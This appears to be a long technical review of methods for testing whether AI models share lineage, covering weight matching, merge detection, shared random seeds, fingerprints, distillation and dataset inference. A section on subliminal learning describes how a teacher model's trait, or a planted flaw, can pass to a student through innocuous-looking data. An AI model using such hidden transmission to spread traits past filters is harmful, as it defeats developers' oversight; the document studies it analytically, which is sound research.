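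The creators attribute the 0.25 to chance, but the geometry of siblings may explain it. Suppose the candidates are two siblings of the suspect, and the three models' changes from the base are orthogonal and each have length 10. The squared distance from the suspect to either candidate is 200. The squared distance to the point halfway between them is 150, because the average of two siblings is closer to the base than either one. If the tool measures squared error, the mixture reduces the error by exactly a quarter. With three such siblings as candidates, it would reduce the error by a third, enough to pass the threshold. Including the base among the single candidates would solve this, since no mixture of siblings would be closer to the suspect than the base is.

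The threshold also misses real merges. Monarch scored only 0.219, so modelDNA classified the result as ambiguous despite estimating the parents' shares accurately. One reason is that the changes in two of Monarch's three parents had a correlation of 0.987, which left little for a mixture to add.

This calculation distinguishes a merge from a model with a single parent, but its fitted shares can also help distinguish a child from a sibling. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from Monarch. When they offered Monarch and two decoys as candidates, the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000, as it should if the child contains the whole of its parent's change. When they left out the true parent and offered its ancestors instead, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. As with subtracting the base, the quality of the result depends on the list of candidates.

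### Are Mistral 7B's versions related?

Mistral has released its 7B model as versions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As Vicuna shows, a version number is not enough to tell whether a developer continued training the old weights or started again. Researchers have treated the Mistral versions in different ways.

Kuditipudi and colleagues call Mistral's versions 0.1 and 0.2 independent in passing, while criticising a method that counts how often one model gives the intended response to prompts written specially for another. Version 0.2 gave the intended response to 70% of the prompts written for version 0.1, a higher rate than any model that others had fine-tuned from version 0.1. They treat this as an example of independent models looking related, but offer no evidence that the two are independent. If Mistral made version 0.2 by continuing to train version 0.1, the method correctly identified them as related.

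Bin Adil and Aamir treat Mistral versions 0.1 and 0.3 as closely related. Their benchmark includes 107 pairs of unrelated models that the tool should not link. They left out pairs such as Zephyr (fine-tuned from 0.1) and Mistral 0.3 because the two "genuinely share lineage". They give no score for the two Mistral versions, but they mention a fine-tuned model that matches both as an example of a tie their tool can't break. In another comparison, the tool's weight similarity was 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape, so such a tie would be strong evidence of shared weights.

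The two claims concern different pairs, so both could be true. Mistral might have trained version 0.2 from scratch and then built version 0.3 from the weights of 0.1. But if it built 0.3 from 0.2, as the numbering suggests, the claims conflict, because 0.1 and 0.3 would most likely share weights only if 0.2 shared them too. Neither group cites a statement from Mistral about how the versions are related. The evidence shows that versions 0.1 and 0.2 respond alike to certain prompts and that 0.1 and 0.3 probably share weights, but not that any two of the versions are independent.

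Mistral has published weights for all three versions, so a weight-matching test could probably settle the question. The answer also affects how accurate the lineage tests appear. If Bin Adil and Aamir had labelled Zephyr and Mistral 0.3 unrelated, a match between the two would have counted as a false positive, and they might not have reported zero false positives.

### When a model inherits only some of its parts

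Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. The larger model has 32 blocks with 14,336 hidden units each, and the smaller has 28 blocks with 8,192 each. Zhu and colleagues used their robust test to compare every block of one model with every block of the other, for a total of 896 comparisons. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁴, chance alone should produce fewer than one match.

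All 28 blocks of the smaller model matched a block of the larger one, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta appears to have removed blocks at regular intervals. In the first block, the surviving hidden units were spread across the original layer. Shared training data is unlikely to produce such an orderly match between blocks, and Meta has confirmed the pruning.

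Llama 3.2 3B can therefore be called "derived", but Meta discarded much of the larger model. The smaller model has fewer blocks and hidden units, and it passes lists of 3,072 numbers between blocks instead of 4,096. Meta could have kept at most three-eighths of the weights in the larger model's hidden layers.

For the still smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the test matched 13 of 16 blocks. Blocks 7 to 11 match every third block of the 8B model, from 9 to 21. If that pattern continues, the three unmatched blocks came from blocks 24, 27 and 30 of the 8B model. The unmatched blocks probably didn't start from random weights, and the test may have lacked the power to detect the link.

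StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that combines parts of a transformer with other kinds of layer, and some of its layers come from Mistral 7B v0.1. Zhu and colleagues applied weight matching to separate tables of weights, including the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and those in the first block. The attention tables control how the model uses earlier tokens.

| Part of the model | p-value |
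|---|---|
| Embedding table | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention: query | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention: key | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention: value | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention: output | 0.010 |
| Hidden layer: G | 0.517 |
| Hidden layer: U | 0.716 |
| Hidden layer: D | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The group concludes that the two models probably share some parts, including the embedding table and some of the attention tables. The hidden layer is harder to interpret, because if the developers had copied it whole, G and U should match as clearly as D does. The rows of D correspond to positions in the list of numbers that passes between blocks, not to hidden units, so the low value for D may mean that the two models use those positions in the same way, rather than that anyone copied the layer. The group did not combine the eight p-values into one because the tables within a block aren't independent of one another.

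A single verdict for the whole model is not very useful here. Someone enforcing a licence needs to know which weights the developers reused, and someone tracing a planted flaw needs to know whether the affected layers are among them. Tests that require whole models to match can also miss partial inheritance. SOLAR-10.7B's developers made it by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA returned "no match" because the number of layers differed.

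### Family names and family trees

Researchers who can see only a model's answers often check their methods against family labels such as "Llama" or "GPT". Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. The study used ten tasks in four languages and repeated each question up to 30 times. Models strongly favor particular answers, and one Qwen model answered 42 every time. Bruckner then predicted that each model belonged to the same family as the model with the most similar answers. This was correct for 59.5% of the 163 models that had another member of their family in the study, compared with 18.4% expected by chance.

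Bruckner took the labels from developers' documentation of which base each model came from. For open families such as Llama, the labels reflect descent fairly well. But 21 models are labelled "gpt", 12 "claude" and 11 "gemini", and their developers disclose little about which models share a pretraining run, so those labels are in effect company names. Two GPT models from separate pretraining runs would count as the same family, even though they might be independent under the separate-initialisation null. They could still answer alike because OpenAI reused data or trained both to behave similarly. Another 17 models from assorted companies are labelled "other", and the method identified only 6% of them correctly.

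Heavy fine-tuning can also hide which base a model came from. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B has a documented Llama base, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer presents as its own, closely matched an open Qwen model. The distance between them was 0.141, while the typical distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140. Bruckner reports this as a statistical finding with possible innocent explanations, not as an accusation. If Palmyra X5 is built on Qwen, a study that labelled models by company would wrongly count that match as a mistake.

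## Models that share a random seed but no parent

Siblings share a trained base model, but models with no common parent can still share the random weights they started from. Suppose Larkfield and Orrin build models of the same design with the same public code, and neither company changes the default seed. Both models start with identical weights, and each company then trains on its own data without contact with the other.

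Neither model derives from the other, so the not-built-from null is true, but the separate-initialisation null is false because both models were trained from the same starting weights θ⁰. Zhu and colleagues' permutation test should reject the separate-initialisation null if the weights of enough hidden units stay close to their initial values.

### When the same seed gives the same weights

A seed determines the sequence of numbers that a random generator produces. The program fills the network's weight tables from that sequence, so two programs get the same starting weights only if they build tables of the same sizes in the same order. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) worked out which changes altered the starting weights in a series of models with about 163 million weights. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, left them unchanged. Adding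 extra weights to the attention layers changed them, because the generator then produced more numbers partway through.

Hardware can also cause two companies to start from different weights, even if they run the same code with the same seed. A computer's main processor and its graphics processors use different random number generators, and when a developer splits a large model across many processors, each may generate its own share of the weights.

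Two training runs can produce identical weights when their whole setup matches, not just the seed. Thomas ran the same code with seed 42 on two rented machines of the same type, more than a month apart, and the weight files were identical after 3.3 billion tokens of training. The retraining of Pythia 2.8B in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* probably fell short of an exact match because it used fewer processors than the original run, and adding numbers in different groups changes the rounding.

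Accidental matches are plausible because programmers reuse a few favourite seeds. Thomas used 42, and Snapchat's *Source code for gigl.common.utils.compute.random* makes 42 the default, with a comment alluding to a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, a model description page, lists 1234 as the seed for the original Pythia models. Two models from one team, or two hobbyists' models built from the same tutorial, could easily start from the same weights by accident, but this is unlikely for models from two large companies with private code.

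### What an untrained model already prefers

Li and colleagues fed random sequences of tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which next token each model ranked highest. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to rank highest, each would do so for about 0.002% of inputs. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, one token ranked highest for between 4% and 10% of inputs. With seed 42 that token was 23062 at every input length, and with seed 43 it was 20694. Both seeds used the same table of token vectors, so the difference came from the rest of the network.

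The pattern is less consistent in small models. A small GPT-2-style model with seed 42 had a different favourite token at each of the three input lengths. A small Llama-style model's favourite also changed with length, and came top only 6 to 9 times in 10,000. A tester could not identify the seed of such a model from its favourite token.

The preferences arise mainly in the hidden layers. A common function in these layers is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so even unrelated inputs produce outputs with positive cosine similarity. If u and v are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(u) × ReLU(v) is 1/(2π), and the average of ReLU(u)² is 1/2. Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. The similarity is 0.49 after a second layer and approaches 1 as layers are added. With a symmetric function such as tanh,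 it stays at zero.

Attention strengthens the effect because, in an untrained model, it roughly averages the vectors of all tokens so far, which cancels much of what is particular to each token and keeps what they share. In a simplified network with one ReLU layer followed by an average over T tokens, the similarity between two unrelated sequences is T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens.

The random weights determine the direction in which all these vectors drift. The token whose vector lies closest to that direction gets a high score regardless of the input. In a check on 100 untrained models, this token actually scored highest 76% of the time.

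### The SeedPrints test

Training acts directly on a model's predictions, so Li and colleagues looked for surviving traces one step earlier, in the final hidden layer. They trained a model from seed 42 and compared its values in that layer with those of its untrained version. The correlation was weak, but consistently higher than for a model that started from another seed. Their SeedPrints test measures this correlation in five steps:

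1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record the values in the final hidden layer.
2. For each model, average the values at each position over all the inputs, and list the positions with the highest averages.
3. Keep the positions that are on both lists.
4. At each of these positions, check whether the two models rank the inputs in the same order. Kendall's τ measures this as the share of input pairs that both models rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.
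5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on two tables of random numbers, and test whether the models' τ values are higher. The test reports a common lineage if p is below 0.01.

The group trained small models from scratch in Llama-style and Qwen-style designs. The table gives p-values from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank.

| Comparison | Llama-style | Qwen-style |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and the model trained from them | 10⁻⁹ to 0.003 | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹¹ |
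| Starting weights and a model trained from another seed | 0.10 to 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Trained model and its own version after further training on stories or code | 10⁻⁸⁹ and 10⁻⁶⁹ | 10⁻⁷¹ and 10⁻⁷⁶ |
| Trained model and a model from another seed, after the same further training | 0.90 and 0.83 | 0.07 and 0.49 |

The test gave the right answer every time. Li and colleagues take the second row as evidence that training on the same data in the same order does not make two models' traces converge, but one model in each of those pairs was untrained and had learned nothing the other could share. The last row is better evidence because both models had trained on the same web text, but it contains only four comparisons.

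The random tables in step 5 may also be a slightly lenient baseline. Li and colleagues justify them with about 2,500 pairs of untrained models, whose correlations centred on zero, but trained models might correlate a little more. Of the eight comparisons in the second row, two have p-values below 0.05 in the Mann–Whitney test and three in their t-test. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result per test on average.

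The experiments leave out the case of Larkfield and Orrin, in which two models start from the same weights and train separately. Each should stay somewhat correlated with those starting weights, so SeedPrints may well report a common lineage. Li and colleagues take such a result to mean that the suspect derives from the other model, which would be wrong here.

Heavy further training weakens the signal. The p-value against Llama 2 was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna 1.5 but 0.002 for CodeLlama, which trained on another 500 billion tokens. Weight matching linked both models to Llama 2 equally clearly.

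### Comparison with earlier fingerprints

Li and colleagues compared SeedPrints with four earlier methods. Intrinsic Fingerprint compares how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer, REEF compares activations, and two methods from a project called HuRef compare weights directly. For all four, they counted a similarity above 0.8 as a match.

None of the four methods could link a model to its own starting weights. The simpler HuRef method, which takes the cosine similarity of all the weights, failed partly because of its cut-off. The similarity between the starting weights and the trained model was 0.58 in the Llama-style models, while models from different seeds scored about 0.3. A cut-off between these values would have separated the two cases.

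The group also reports that all the earlier methods failed once a model had trained further on computer code, but this holds only for the Llama-style model, where the four similarities ranged from 0.12 to 0.59. In the Qwen-style experiment, three of the four methods recognised the model after it had trained on code, and neither HuRef method made any mistakes. Intrinsic Fingerprint wrongly linked both unrelated Qwen-style models that came from another seed. Only SeedPrints was right throughout, but its advantage over HuRef depends on the model's design.

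### Fingerprints in the text

SeedPrints requires access to a model's hidden layers, but Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, studied how much of a model's training history can be detected from its writing alone. They gave models the first 50 characters of web pages to continue, then trained classifiers to tell which model had produced each text. One classifier used only word-piece frequencies, and the other was a pretrained transformer that could also detect more complex patterns.

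| Models to tell apart | Chance | Word-piece frequencies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public 7-billion-weight models from different developers | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Three sizes of model, same data | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Three 1-billion-weight models, different starts and data orders | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Three 1-billion-weight models, different starts, same data order | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

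Even when models train on the same data in the same order, different starting weights leave a faint but detectable mark, which the group calls a natural fingerprint. A classifier identified it correctly 39.9% of the time on a three-way choice, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. That is very weak evidence about any single text, though it could add up over thousands.

The group also trained models with the same starting weights and different data orders. The word-piece classifier told these apart about as well as models that differed in both respects, so data order seems to affect word choice more than the starting weights do. The effects of both faded when the group extended training from 100 billion to a trillion tokens. A tester who has only text is therefore unlikely to discover that two fully trained models share a seed. The result is also some reassurance that a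 shared seed won't make two models behave alike.

### Which Pythia models share a start

Van der Wal and colleagues changed the starting weights and the make-up of the batches together in their main set of repeated Pythia runs, so those runs can't show which of the two caused a difference. The training data may also have affected comparisons at the two smallest sizes. According to an unsigned note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the reference models with 14 and 31 million weights had trained on the deduplicated Pile, while the new runs used the standard one. EleutherAI corrected the labels in February 2026.

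EleutherAI also released six runs of the 160-million-weight model, meant to separate the two sources of randomness. According to van der Wal and colleagues' notes on the collection, the three "data-seed" runs differ from the original only in data order, and the three "weight-seed" runs differ only in starting weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the published files and found that the weight-seed runs do not fit this description. At step 0, their weights differed from the original's by a relative distance of about √2, as expected for separately drawn random weights. But at step 1, the rows of weights that were compared matched the original's exactly. In the finished models, those rows were scaled-down copies of their step 1 values, which is the effect of weight decay, a gradual shrinking of weights during training. It seems that something reset the weights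 at the beginning of training, and that these runs share both their starting weights and their data order with the original. If so, they can't be used to measure the effect of different starting weights.

The same paper confirmed that the data-seed runs have the same starting weights as the original model, and that the first three ordinary repeat runs do not. The table shows how two of the null hypotheses apply when a tester compares each type of run with the original. The training-run null here covers only the order of the training examples.

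| Run compared with the original | Starting weights | Data order | Separate-initialisation null | Training-run null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeat (seeds 1 to 3) | Different | Different | True | True |
| Data-seed run | Same | Different | False | True |
| Weight-seed run, as labelled | Different | Same | True | False |
| Weight-seed run, as published | Apparently same | Same | False | False |

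The early releases of Pythia 2.8B and its deduplicated version almost certainly share a start but not a data order, so they belong with the data-seed runs. The blog post that reported a similarity of 0.993 between them after 1,000 steps also describes retraining the 70-million-weight deduplicated model from its published start on the wrong version of the Pile. After 1,000 steps, the retrained model's similarity to the published one was 0.92. A shared start therefore leaves a similarity of this order even when the data differ.

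The similarity between the two 2.8B models then fell to 0.48 at step 16,000 and 0.37 at step 64,000, and ended at 0.43. Li and colleagues' small models from different seeds scored about 0.3 after training, so a final value of 0.43 would be weak evidence of a shared start on its own, and the conclusion rests on the early checkpoints. For the other Pythia sizes, the common seed of 1234 makes a shared start likely, and anyone can check by comparing the published step-0 files.

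### Staying connected in weight space

A shared start also affects whether developers can combine two models. If the models have finished weights θ_A and θ_B, the points λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B for λ between 0 and 1 form a straight line between them, with their average at λ = 0.5. Researchers call the pair linearly mode connected if every model along the line performs about as well as the two at its ends.

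Averaging the weights of two models that started from different random weights usually produces a model that performs badly. For example, if unit 5 handles dates in one model and brackets in the other, the averaged unit does neither job. Researchers have found curved paths between such models along which performance stays good, but only by searching for them.

A shared seed is often not enough for a straight path either. Frankle and colleagues tested this in 2020 by copying a network at different points in training and continuing the two copies with different random choices. In their larger image-recognition networks, copies made before training ended up unconnected. Copies were connected if they were made after roughly the first 1.5% to 20% of training, depending on the network.

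Averaging the weights of two models may help distinguish a shared seed from a shared parent. If the average of two large models works nearly as well as either one, they probably share some training as well as a seed. Nobody appears to have tried this test on the Pythia pairs, and results from image networks may not carry over to language models.

### Passing on traits through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those data also came to prefer owls, even when they removed every mention of owls from the data. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

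They also proved a theorem that explains why the start matters. Suppose teacher and student both start at θ⁰, and one small training step moves the teacher to θ⁰ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that learns to copy those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

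Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, not at all in that direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap can then be positive or negative.

The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas real training has millions. Schrodi and colleagues, also in 2025, found that in practice the trait passes through about 5% to 8% of the training tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training largely removed the effect.

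In the experiments on large language models, the "shared initialisation" was a shared base model, which is much more than a shared seed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* comes closer to the case of a shared seed alone by studying traits that pass between separate Pythia runs. The weight-seed runs seem to share both starting weights and data order with Pythia 160M, yet traits passed between them much less well than results within the original model would have predicted. One possible reason given in the paper is that the optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of earlier updates. If these survived the reset, the runs would have moved apart from the same weights. Shared starting weights therefore don't guarantee that traits will pass easily.

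### Two ways to see a shared seed

If Larkfield accuses Orrin of taking its model, a shared seed is an innocent explanation for similarities between the two models. The starting weights contain nothing from Larkfield's training, and anyone who runs the same code with seed 42 can generate them in seconds. If both companies kept early checkpoints, Orrin can answer the accusation by regenerating the starting weights and showing that both models were close to them early in training.

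The dispute then turns on whether the models have anything else in common, which calls for the conditional null used for siblings, with the starting weights in place of the base model:

θ₁ ⊥ θ₂ | θ⁰

As with siblings, the tester can subtract θ⁰ from both models and compare the changes, allowing for any training data the models share. If Larkfield shuffled its data separately from generating its initial weights, it can also test Orrin's model against that data order, which sharing initial weights doesn't affect.

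The shared seed matters in a different way to a hospital that uses Orrin's model to check the answers of Larkfield's. The hospital needs the two models to make different mistakes, whoever owns them, and their common starting point is a reason they might not. If Orrin also trains on text from Larkfield's model, a flaw in that model could pass to Orrin's through text that looks harmless, and filtering might not stop it.

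It is unknown how much a shared seed alone makes two models more likely to make the same mistakes. The fingerprints that Suzuki and colleagues studied fade, which suggests that a shared seed has little effect on text after long training. Shared data is probably a much larger cause of shared mistakes. A researcher could measure the seed's effect directly by counting how often the Pythia data-seed runs make the same mistakes as the original model and comparing this with the ordinary repeat runs. A developer who needs two models to fail separately can avoid any dependence from a shared seed simply by choosing a new one for the second model.

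## Students trained on another model's outputs

A model can start from its own random weights and still learn from another model. Suppose Orrin sends Larkfield's chatbot several million questions and trains its own randomly initialized network on the answers. Orrin's model is then the student and Larkfield's is the teacher. The not-built-from null is false for this pair because Orrin used Larkfield's outputs. Zhu and colleagues would still count the models as independent because their starting weights were drawn separately.

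### What a student learns from

Distillation originally meant training on the teacher's probabilities. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the usual objective. For each token to be predicted, the student tries to reduce

L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to token i and sᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Ordinary training rewards only the token that actually came next. A student also learns what else the teacher thought plausible. In Sanh and colleagues' example, a sentence about the beginning of a beautiful something, the teacher favours "day" and "life" but leaves a little probability for "future", "story" and "world".

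Developers often divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 raises the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 2.

An outsider such as Orrin usually gets only text from a commercial service, so it has to train on the answers as if people had written them. Orrin needs more answers because text alone carries less information about the teacher.

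### Why relabelling hidden units doesn't expose a student

Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis, θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, is strictly false for Larkfield's model θ₁ and Orrin's model θ₂. If Larkfield had started from other random weights, its chatbot would have given somewhat different answers, and Orrin's model, trained on those answers, would have ended up with different weights. Zhu and colleagues treat the training data as a fixed part of the training process, but data generated by θ₁ varies with θ₁.

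One might therefore expect the exact permutation test to reject. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that θ₂ is independent of θ₁. The following argument extends it to students:

1. Larkfield's training treats all hidden units alike, so θ₁ and any relabelled version π(θ₁) are equally probable results of it.
2. Relabelling leaves every answer unchanged. If O(θ) stands for a model's outputs on all possible prompts, then O(π(θ₁)) = O(θ₁). Someone who knows only the outputs still has no reason to think θ₁ more probable than π(θ₁).
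3. Orrin's final weights depend on those outputs and on Orrin's own random choices r, so θ₂ = B(O(θ₁), r), where B is Orrin's training process. If Larkfield's model had been π(θ₁), Orrin would have got exactly the same student.
4. The pairs (θ₁, θ₂) and (π(θ₁), θ₂) are therefore equally probable. The original has no advantage over its relabelled copies, and the p-value is as evenly spread as it would be for two unrelated models.

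At a 5% cut-off, the test flags a student 5% of the time, whether Orrin trained on a thousand answers or a billion. (Relabelling does change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and so the last digits of its results, but this tiny effect applies equally to Zhu and colleagues' own theorem.)

In the earlier example of a layer with four hidden units, a student can learn all four of model A's jobs from A's answers, but the answers don't show which unit does which job. The student is equally likely to end up with the jobs in any of the 24 orders.

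The null hypothesis that the test really checks is wider than the one Zhu and colleagues state:

(θ₁, θ₂) has the same distribution as (π(θ₁), θ₂), for every relabelling π

Independent models satisfy this condition, and so do a teacher and a student trained only on the teacher's outputs. A tiny p-value means that θ₂ contains information about how θ₁'s hidden units are numbered, which a student can't learn from outputs alone.

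The argument doesn't extend to the robust test, which ignores positions and flagged even the layers that Zhu and colleagues had retrained from random weights. Those layers learned from much more detailed information than Orrin does, since each copied one layer's full output while the rest of the model stayed in place. It is not known whether the robust test would flag a student trained only on a chatbot's answers.

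### Students that see inside the teacher

Step 3 fails if the student's training uses anything that relabelling would change. Suppose Orrin obtained Larkfield's weights, started from new random weights, and trained its unit 5 to give the same values as Larkfield's unit 5. A relabelled teacher would produce a different student. In the four-unit layer, the positions would match exactly, with a p-value of 1/24. In a layer with thousands of units, the p-value would be tiny, even though Orrin had copied no weights.

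The training objective of DistilBERT, a student of Google's model BERT, falls between these cases. Sanh and colleagues added a term that aligns the direction of the student's hidden-state vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between blocks, with the direction of the teacher's. Relabelling the units inside a hidden layer doesn't change these vectors, so weight matching on hidden units should still miss a student trained this way from random weights. But Zhu and colleagues' weight-distance test also shuffles the positions in the vectors, and the alignment term ties each position in the student to the same position in the teacher, so that test should tend to reject independence. Two tests that both give exact p-values for independent models could therefore disagree about the same student.

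### DistilGPT2 also started from its teacher's weights

Zhu and colleagues' experiments include DistilGPT2, a six-block model that Hugging Face made from OpenAI's twelve-block GPT-2. The robust test gave a value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶³ for the pair, similar to the 3.0 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's earlier GPT model, which the group counts as independent of both, scored 0.36 against GPT-2 and 0.77 against DistilGPT2. These values come from gated imitations of each model's first hidden layer and aren't exact p-values, but those for the related pairs are lower by at least 60 orders of magnitude.

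The group labels DistilGPT2 as dependent, although it counts a model distilled from another's outputs as independent. The two labels are compatible if DistilGPT2 inherited weights from GPT-2, which the documentation suggests but does not state. Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, the model's description page, says only that the procedure was similar to DistilBERT's. Sanh and colleagues report that they built DistilBERT's starting weights by taking every second layer of BERT. Hugging Face's *Distil*, the notes that accompany the training code, says that the company applied the same method to GPT-2. It also says that the company started its student from a few of the teacher's layers, but mentions only BERT there.

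Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) state in *What Survives Distillation?* that DistilGPT2 started from every other layer of GPT-2. They refer to the DistilBERT paper for the method, so they may have drawn the same inference from the same documents. One of their measurements supports the claim, though they interpret that measurement differently.

Each block in these models has twelve attention heads, which look up information from earlier in the text. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 helps to complete sentences about a span of years, where the second year must be later than the first. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 1 of layer 4 does the same job in DistilGPT2, and that the two heads' attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945. They describe this as the student moving the mechanism into its shallower stack. A simpler explanation is that Hugging Face copied layer 9 of the teacher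 into position 4 of the student, and the paper's own scheme also pairs these two layers. Heads within a layer are interchangeable, like hidden units, so a student that had learned only from outputs would be equally likely to use any of the twelve. The head numbers would therefore match by chance 1 time in 12, which makes the match modest evidence alone, but it fits with the other evidence.

Developers copy layers from the teacher into the student because it works. Sanh and colleagues found that starting DistilBERT from random weights instead lowered its average score on a set of language tasks by 3.69 points, more than removing any single part of the training objective. *Pre-trained Summarization Distillation* (2020) uses the same approach for text summarisers, making a student with three decoder layers by copying layers 0, 6 and 11 of the teacher's twelve.

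The word "distilled" therefore covers at least two relationships, one in which the student inherits weights and one in which it inherits only behaviour. The DeepSeek models in Wu and colleagues' experiments are harder to classify because each has both a teacher (R1) and a parent (a Qwen or Llama model). The table compares each kind of student with its teacher.

| Student | Starting weights | Separate-initialisation null, as Zhu and colleagues apply it | Training-run null | Not-built-from null |
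|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin's model | New random numbers | True | False | False |
| DistilGPT2 | Probably half of the teacher's layers | False | False | False |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-based student of R1 | A finished Qwen model | True, if Qwen and R1 started separately | False | False |

A weight test would match DeepSeek's student to Qwen but not to R1. Someone who read only the word "distilled" in the model's name might mistake the match with Qwen for evidence of distillation, but the match comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

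### Dataset inference

Tests that compare weights miss students because a student learns from the teacher's outputs, not its weights. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposes a test for whether the suspect model used the owner's private training data, by any route. Its null hypothesis is in effect that the suspect learned nothing from that data. This is false for a copy of the owner's weights, a new model trained on the stolen data, and a student trained on the owner's model, because the teacher's answers pass on some of what it learned.

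The method relies on slight memorisation. An image classifier tends to be more confident on its training pictures than on new ones, so changing its answer on a training picture takes a larger disturbance. Maini and colleagues show this in a simple linear model, where each example has a useful part and D random numbers with variance σ². After one pass through the training examples, the model's weights contain the sum of their random parts. When the model meets a training example again, that example's random numbers are multiplied by themselves, which adds Dσ² on average to its margin (how far it lies on the right side of the decision boundary). For a new example, the corresponding products average zero.

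The gap of Dσ² doesn't shrink as the training set grows, but it is hard to see in one example because the other training examples add noise with a standard deviation of about √(mD) × σ². With 50,000 training examples and D = 900, the gap is only 0.13 standard deviations, and someone guessing whether a single example was in the training set is right 52.6% of the time. Averaging over many examples removes most of the noise.

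For real networks, the test has three steps:

1. The owner takes a picture, adds noise in a random direction and increases it until the suspect changes its answer. Thirty repeats with different kinds of noise give thirty distances for each picture.
2. Beforehand, the owner has trained a small network on the distances from her own model to score whether a picture came from her private set or from public data. Low scores mean "private".
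3. She compares the suspect's average scores on private and public pictures with a one-sided t-test. The null hypothesis is that the private ones score no lower. If she rejects it, she declares the model stolen, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

In its standard form, the statistic in step 3 is

t = (x̄ᵤ − x̄ᵥ) / √(sᵤ²/n + sᵥ²/n)

where x̄ᵤ and x̄ᵥ are the average scores on n public and n private pictures, and sᵤ² and sᵥ² are the variances. The table gives the p-values from ten private pictures, for two standard collections of small photographs.

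| Suspect | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New model of another design, trained on the private data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Student trained on the private data and the owner's model's outputs | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Student trained on the owner's model's probabilities for other pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Student trained on the owner's model's labels for other pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
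| Model trained separately on other data | 0.675 | 1 |

The data thief in the third row could evade both the exact weight test and the data-order test, but dataset inference easily detects the new model. The method is weakest on the students most like Orrin's, which were not trained on the private pictures. With ten pictures, it could not link the student to the owner on CIFAR100 in either case, although more pictures would raise its power. Maini and colleagues report that fewer than 50 were enough for a 1% false positive rate in most of their scenarios.

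### When similar data looks like stolen data

The null hypothesis doesn't cover models trained on similar data, and an honest competitor's model may well have been trained that way. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports an experiment that split CIFAR10 randomly into two halves and trained the owner's model on one and an independent model on the other. Dataset inference flagged the independent model as stolen with high confidence, though the two models shared no training images. The paper suggests the same problem could arise commercially if two companies buy data from a vendor that generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client.

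Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, also found false positives when the tester could only query the suspect, and offered a mathematical explanation. In Maini and colleagues' linear model, suppose the owner reveals k private examples and sets the cut-off halfway between the margins expected with and without theft. The probability of accusing an innocent model is then

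1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With 50,000 training examples and D = 10, it is 49% if the owner reveals ten examples and still 31% if she reveals 10,000. A larger D would help, but in the noisy setting they study, a model with D = 1,000 could classify at most 62% of new examples correctly.

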